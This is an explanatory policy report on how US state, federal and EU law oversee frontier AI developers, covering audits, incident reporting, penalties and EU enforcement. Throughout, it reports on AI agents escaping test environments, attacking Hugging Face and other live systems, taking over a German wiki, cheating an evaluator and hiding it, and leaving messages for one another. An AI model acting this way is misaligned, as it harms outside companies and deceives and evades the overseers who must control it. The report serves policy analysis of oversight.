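Many checks on AI companies apply when they release a model, but a model can have important effects long before then. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack is one example, and a model that helps engineers build its successor is another. Brinsa notes that METR dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, so its timeline included both public models and unreleased ones that a list of product launches would have missed.

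Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment for this reason. In a step toward this, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a study of whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the study, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI's safety committee also oversees how the company develops its models, but the strongest measure the California agreement mentions is halting a release, which may be little help with a prototype the company never means to release.

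Employees are often the only people who could tell outsiders about such a model. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

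California partly filled this gap with a law, SB 53, that took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices AI agents leaving messages for one another might not qualify, and the law does not protect a disclosure to a journalist.

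### Who chooses the examiners?

Companies have reasonable grounds for controlling what outside examiners publish. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Every organisation that holds such information is also another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

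Speed and expertise are further reasons for companies to work with examiners they know. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so the system might no longer exist by the time a slow official inspection is finished. Few people outside the industry can judge the evidence, and even the European Union's AI Office gets technical help from METR.

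Critics reply that companies choose and pay their own examiners. The complaint about pay applies poorly to METR, which took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have done with theirs. Accenture is a more questionable choice because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

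The complaint about choice is harder to answer. METR depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. During the November assessment, Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa. METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism so far, since Anthropic gave it more after the harsh review in May. But METR has no right to that access, and a company with more to hide might never have granted it.

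Independent examiners would still need a standard to measure a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts have to rely on judgment, she wants the evidence to be public so that others can dispute their conclusions. This is a strong objection to a system in which the public sees only the conclusions.

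Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. Companies choose and pay their accountants too, but in the United States a public board inspects the accounting firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They would also let auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is a good reason not to publish evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that can protect secrets.

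## What must AI developers do under United States law?

No US federal law requires AI developers to show a new model to the government before releasing it. The federal measures of 2026 rely on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no authority can enforce as such. The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, especially California. Older laws on consumer protection and computer crime also apply to AI companies, but they leave most decisions about training and releasing models to the companies.

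### Voluntary review before release

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to order companies to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Trump's own approach was voluntary. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, he gave officials 60 days to design a framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days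 before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline at every step. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models, and nobody can enforce it in court. It is also narrow because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking.

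According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft from May would have given the government more time, up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The think tank CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, saw the delay and the softer wording as further signs of how much influence technology executives have over the White House.

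Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Her sources said it covered closed models, which only their developers can run or modify freely, if they were "state-of-the-art" and posed a national security risk. Neither term was clearly defined. The framework appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worried Washington.

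The framework also seems to miss much of what happens before a release. Officials reportedly asked for models that were as close to launch as possible, so they might never see a prototype that a company doesn't intend to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan notes a partial exception, which is that a company may have to limit its own employees' access to a model during the 30-day review.

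Critics on opposite sides of the debate over regulation objected to the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" created behind closed doors. Five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards and haphazard responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

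These criticisms are compatible. A company that wants federal contracts and goodwill may find a voluntary review hard to refuse, which gives officials some power over releases. But the public cannot see how officials use that power or whether they treat competing companies alike. The framework may therefore give the government better information about new models but also make it harder to hold the government to account.

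### The Accord and the task force

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the summer's break-ins. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not sign. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The layers are an internal safety team, technical controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that reviews compliance.

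Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". In Basu's reading, the Accord made self-regulation the government's official response to the safety failures, but its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for something tougher.

The Accord sets no penalties, names no enforcer and does not require anyone to publish what auditors find. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the text gives no consequences for a company that ignores it. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company has again let its agents reach the internet without permission. The auditor can tell the company's management and board, but under the Accord no one has to tell the public or a government agency, and the company faces no penalty for ignoring the finding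 or hiring a different auditor the next year. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

Trump then set up a body to follow the pledges through. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

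| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

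The Accord's dates make compliance easier to check. If SpaceX has not named an auditor by the new year, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on the last day, because the Accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The last promise is weaker still, since it commits companies only to aim to hold a meeting. Anthropic already works with several outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor may change little there. It could matter more at SpaceX, since xAI had one of the lowest scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

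The task force cannot make any of this compulsory. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general authority to license or fine private companies. He answers to the president, who answers to voters, so the public has some indirect influence over the task force. But companies face no legal consequence for ignoring the task force.

The best argument for the Accord is that the companies signed it quickly, within weeks of the worst disclosures and while Congress was still negotiating. Its four layers could become a template for a later law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, also argues that existing laws would punish a company that neglected security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

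### What older federal laws can do

The most useful existing law is probably the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against a company that lies about its products, including their safety. Federal law does not require a company to hire an auditor, but one that falsely tells its customers it has done so may be violating the Act. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

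The FTC can also compel companies to provide information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. Its remedies can include requiring a company to delete its models. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about how it used their data, had to delete facial recognition models it had built with their pictures.

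However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. It must also show that the company violated consumer law. If a company releases a dangerous model but describes it honestly, the FTC could try to show that the release was unfair to consumers, but a court might well disagree.

Writing new rules under old statutes has become riskier for agencies too. Federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* argues that the FTC already has some authority to regulate deceptive advertising that uses AI, but that the loss of deference makes it harder for agencies to extend old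 laws to AI. The change matters more for AI because models can develop unexpected abilities and even experts understand the technology poorly. An agency that tried to turn the 1914 law into a licensing system for frontier models would probably lose in court.

Computer crime law could apply to the 2026 break-ins, and Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent. That makes it much harder to apply to a developer whose agents attacked a real company during a test meant to stay inside a closed environment than to a criminal who directs an agent at a hospital's records.

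### The bills that stalled

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in the House of Representatives to fill these gaps, called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that much of the draft closely resembled state law. Developers would have to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, publish important changes within 30 days, and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. They would also need confidential ways to report serious incidents and catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

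Under the draft, organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would audit developers, who would have to report any hazard the auditors found. A developer that failed to do so, or broke another rule, would face a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article quotes industry criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime". Compared with the Accord, the draft would add an enforcer and a penalty, and the government would help decide who is fit to audit.

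Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI. She told Nolan's newsletter that oversight belongs where it can be "seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian regulator, but it works largely in secret, which makes its oversight hard for the public to question.

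King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would make NSA testing compulsory. Developers would have to hand over everything needed to run a covered model, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They would also have to enter frontier models in a public register before selling them. But the bill would not give officials the power to stop a release. A company could release its model even if the NSA had not finished the tests within 21 days, and the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements about the results.

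In the Senate, Mark Warner made the most direct attempt to pass a law. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced his Secure AI Development Act in July. It would require testing of the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment, but reporting safety incidents would be voluntary. In the autumn, Warner tried to get the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board that would have access to new models 45 days before their release. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

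Cruz could block the bill alone because Warner was seeking unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. It works well for uncontroversial measures. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Senators never voted on an AI Safety Board, so the episode does not show that most of them opposed one.

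Cruz did support some federal action. After the June order, he called on Congress to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China or restricting Americans' free expression" (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*). By September he was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. People involved said it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

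*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senate negotiators were considering. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, which no American authority clearly has the power to do today. But on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

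Another pair of senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A bill they introduced in 2025 would have fined developers at least $1 million for each day they broke its rules on testing advanced systems. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the newly elected Congress.

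### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose author had focused on making companies disclose what they do.

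The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them.

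The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary document partly binding. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for a certain danger and skips the test, it has broken the law. But the law gives the public little protection against a company that openly weakens its framework, because the company can rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Dropping a commitment to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would therefore not break SB 53.

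SB 53 covers more of developers' internal use of models than the federal review does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This gives a public body some information about models that customers may never see. But the office cannot order a company to stop using such a model, and the summaries are not open to the public.

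Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

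It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, although a state would surely want to know when hundreds of AI agents attack another company's live systems. No one was physically hurt, so the loss of control would not count by itself. According to the UN's scientific panel, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which might bring the case under the rule on deception. But a lawyer for the company could answer that nothing the agents did made a catastrophe materially more likely.

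The public has so far learned very little from the reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of combined, anonymous information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. There are fair reasons for this, since a detailed report could help hackers or reveal trade secrets, and companies may be more candid in private. But until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot even compare the number of official reports with the number of incidents that companies and researchers have made public.

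Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and as of early December 2026 no penalty is publicly known to have been imposed. The state's suit against OpenAI over the break-ins relies instead on older, general laws, which may suit the case better because they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

### New York's RAISE Act and other states

New York's legislature passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version barred developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest close to California's law. The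 amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
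| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The new office within the Department of Financial Services may be the most promising part of the New York law. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff know how to question large companies that are reluctant to disclose information. The office will be able to issue regulations, which could make the duties more precise as the technology changes. However, it will lack a bank supervisor's most important powers. It cannot withdraw an AI developer's licence, because developers do not need one.

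Other states have often regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026 Texas has prohibited developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025. These laws may stop specific abuses, but they do not require a frontier developer to justify training or releasing a general-purpose model. In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International.

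### Is a million dollars enough?

According to a securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $128,000 a minute. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals just under eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes.

This comparison makes the law look weaker than it is in one respect. The maximum penalty applies to each violation, and a company that misled the public in several reports might have committed several violations. It is unclear how a court would count them, but even a hundred violations at the maximum penalty would cost Anthropic about 13 hours of revenue.

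A small fine can deter a large company if the company would lose more by breaking the rule than by following it, counting the damage to its reputation. Publishing a framework costs a company like Anthropic or Google very little, so the prospect of a $1 million fine and an embarrassing lawsuit is probably enough to make it publish one. But a company earning around $185 million a day could gain far more by hiding a serious incident to avoid delaying an important release than it would risk in fines.

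Legislators have considered penalties that grow with the cost of training a model. For a first violation that caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million.

### Should federal law override the states?

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for the federal government. Both are forms of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Amodei had called such a ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods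 and plans for reducing risk.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws. The government has to ask judges to strike them down, and if a state law doesn't conflict with a federal statute, it needs some other legal ground, such as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states.

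Supporters of preemption want one national rule. Cruz warns of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws, and the two existing frontier laws already differ in small ways. After a serious incident, a company may have to report to one office in California within 15 days and another in New York within 72 hours, while its engineers are still investigating. If all fifty states had such laws, reporting could distract the company from the investigation.

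Another argument for a national rule is democratic. Companies usually offer the same model nationwide, so they may follow California's requirements everywhere. People in Ohio then live with rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it is right that a state emergency office cannot easily judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each provision of OpenAI's proposal to help Congress decide what to do with it.

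Opponents of preemption answer that there is no federal rule to replace the state ones. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act now and left only the Accord, frontier developers would lose their only binding duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A very broad federal law might also override the general consumer protection rules that state attorneys general use against AI companies. The cost of complying with different state laws is also easy to overstate for frontier developers, because California and New York require much the same documents and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the lawyers.

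The disagreement is partly about what Congress would offer in exchange for ending the state laws. The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would have given the federal government power to block unsafe models, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state. Giving up the state laws for that power might be reasonable if a named agency held it and had enough staff and information to use it. It would be a bad trade if the state laws ended at once but the federal duties did not take effect until regulations were written years later.

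Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. California's and New York's laws would then still provide protection if a federal agency did nothing. This would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules, but Congress could address part of their complaint by letting one incident report count in every state. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

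## How far does the European Union's AI Act reach?

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market in all 27 member states. No American authority can clearly order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 and has not yet used the strongest ones.

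### Which companies and models the Act covers

Most duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider whether or not it charges for the model, and wherever it has its headquarters. A pharmacy chain that puts another company's chatbot on its website is not the provider of the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

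Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's examples of systemic risk include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

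The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

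The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.
- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties go further than California's SB 53. A company that openly weakened its safety framework could comply with SB 53 and still break the AI Act if its safeguards no longer matched the risk. But the Act requires providers to assess risk one model at a time, so no provider has to account for the combined effect of the industry's models. It also excludes military and national security uses.

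### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and has told other providers to expect more requests for information.

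A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, much as it does under a voluntary framework, but here a regulator sees the reasoning and can reject it. It is less certain whether the regulator can check the facts behind that reasoning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

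The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. The EU's definition of an incident is broader than California's, since it does not require death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. But it still depends mostly on damage, so a company might not have to report a near miss that would have warned the AI Office of more serious incidents to come.

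### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers form a rough sequence, though it does not have to use every one of them in every case.

| Power | What it allows | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand technical documents, test results and other evidence | 91 |
| Evaluate a model | Test the model, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help | 92 |
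| Require measures | Order the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |
| Fine | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

The Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also vote by simple majority to raise an alert about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model and require measures. This gives people outside the Commission a formal way to start the process, but they cannot make the AI Office complete it.

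The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice". If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement may remove a danger sooner than years of litigation would, but the public might never get an official judgment on what the company did wrong.

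The AI Office can restrict models from the European market under Article 93, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. His more serious doubt is that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model on the internet.

A recall would achieve even less against internal deployment. If the AI Office withdrew a model from sale in Europe, its developer could keep using it in California, where its agents could still attack a European company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can also reply that it has already shut down the model in question and is using a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed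 the problem. Such an order would address the cause of the 2026 break-ins more directly than a recall.

### How much is 3 per cent?

At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. A fine of three per cent of that would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than eight minutes' revenue.

For now, Anthropic's real maximum would be lower, because the Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year and the company has grown very fast. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. The Commission can impose much less than the maximum, but a fine of this size could still outweigh what a company gains by hiding an incident.

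A provider can be fined for withholding information as well as for unsafe conduct. Article 101 sets the same maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for these failures. Fines for withholding information matter because the AI Office knows little about a company's internal models unless the company answers its questions.

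### The first test

In late August 2026, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world. It asked about security, outside testing and copyright, among other things. It did not name the companies at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported.

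OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

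These questions go well beyond what most readers of the companies' blog posts could hope to have answered, and a company that gives a misleading reply risks a fine. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The companies are therefore already having to explain themselves, at least in private, but the consequences remain untested.

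OpenAI has reported some incidents but not others. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for the next such incident. OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki that its agents had taken over, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web considers the date crucial because the Act requires providers to report without undue delay. OpenAI did not report an episode in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Act required it to do so.

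Outside researchers discovered the wiki episode, and the AI Office could not have asked about it if nobody had noticed. Experts on the Scientific Panel worry that many incidents go unreported, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article.

### Does the Act apply to tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible legal defence, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He called it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

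The same article makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although hundreds of agents attacked a live website, OpenAI intended them to stay in a closed environment. Its lawyers could argue that the attack was an accident during a laboratory test, so the exception doesn't apply.

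An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, but Article 2(8) contains no exception for escapes.

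The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the law:

- **Duties before release.** The Commission told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Its guidelines treat whatever the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model. If a research prototype came from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, the provider's duties could therefore cover the prototype.
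- **Internal use.** The Commission told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this where the use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. This fits a model that writes code for a commercial chatbot better than one taking a cybersecurity test.
- **The other model.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to say that the case concerned only research.

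Stanciuc reports that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly. It would then be objecting to OpenAI's preparations, and would not need to show that the test itself was illegal. This is probably the Commission's most promising argument for a model that was already on the market, but it is much weaker for a prototype with no connection to any product.

The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that a fine for its earlier conduct would be retroactive. It could not use that argument to defend poor safeguards that remained in place after 2 August.

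The Act is also limited by geography. It covers American providers that sell models in Europe, even if they train and test them in the United States, but they must assess only risks to the EU. The Commission's theory would be hard to apply to an agent's intrusion into an Australian statistics portal unless the intrusion also affected people or businesses in Europe. A company that built an extremely capable model in Texas, used it only in-house and sold nothing in the EU would have no duties under these rules.

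Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding such questions case by case does not give enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to publish its interpretation, and he wants lawmakers to amend the Act if the exemption proves too broad. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, so judges may settle the matter, but probably not for several years.

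### Staff, delays and pressure from Washington

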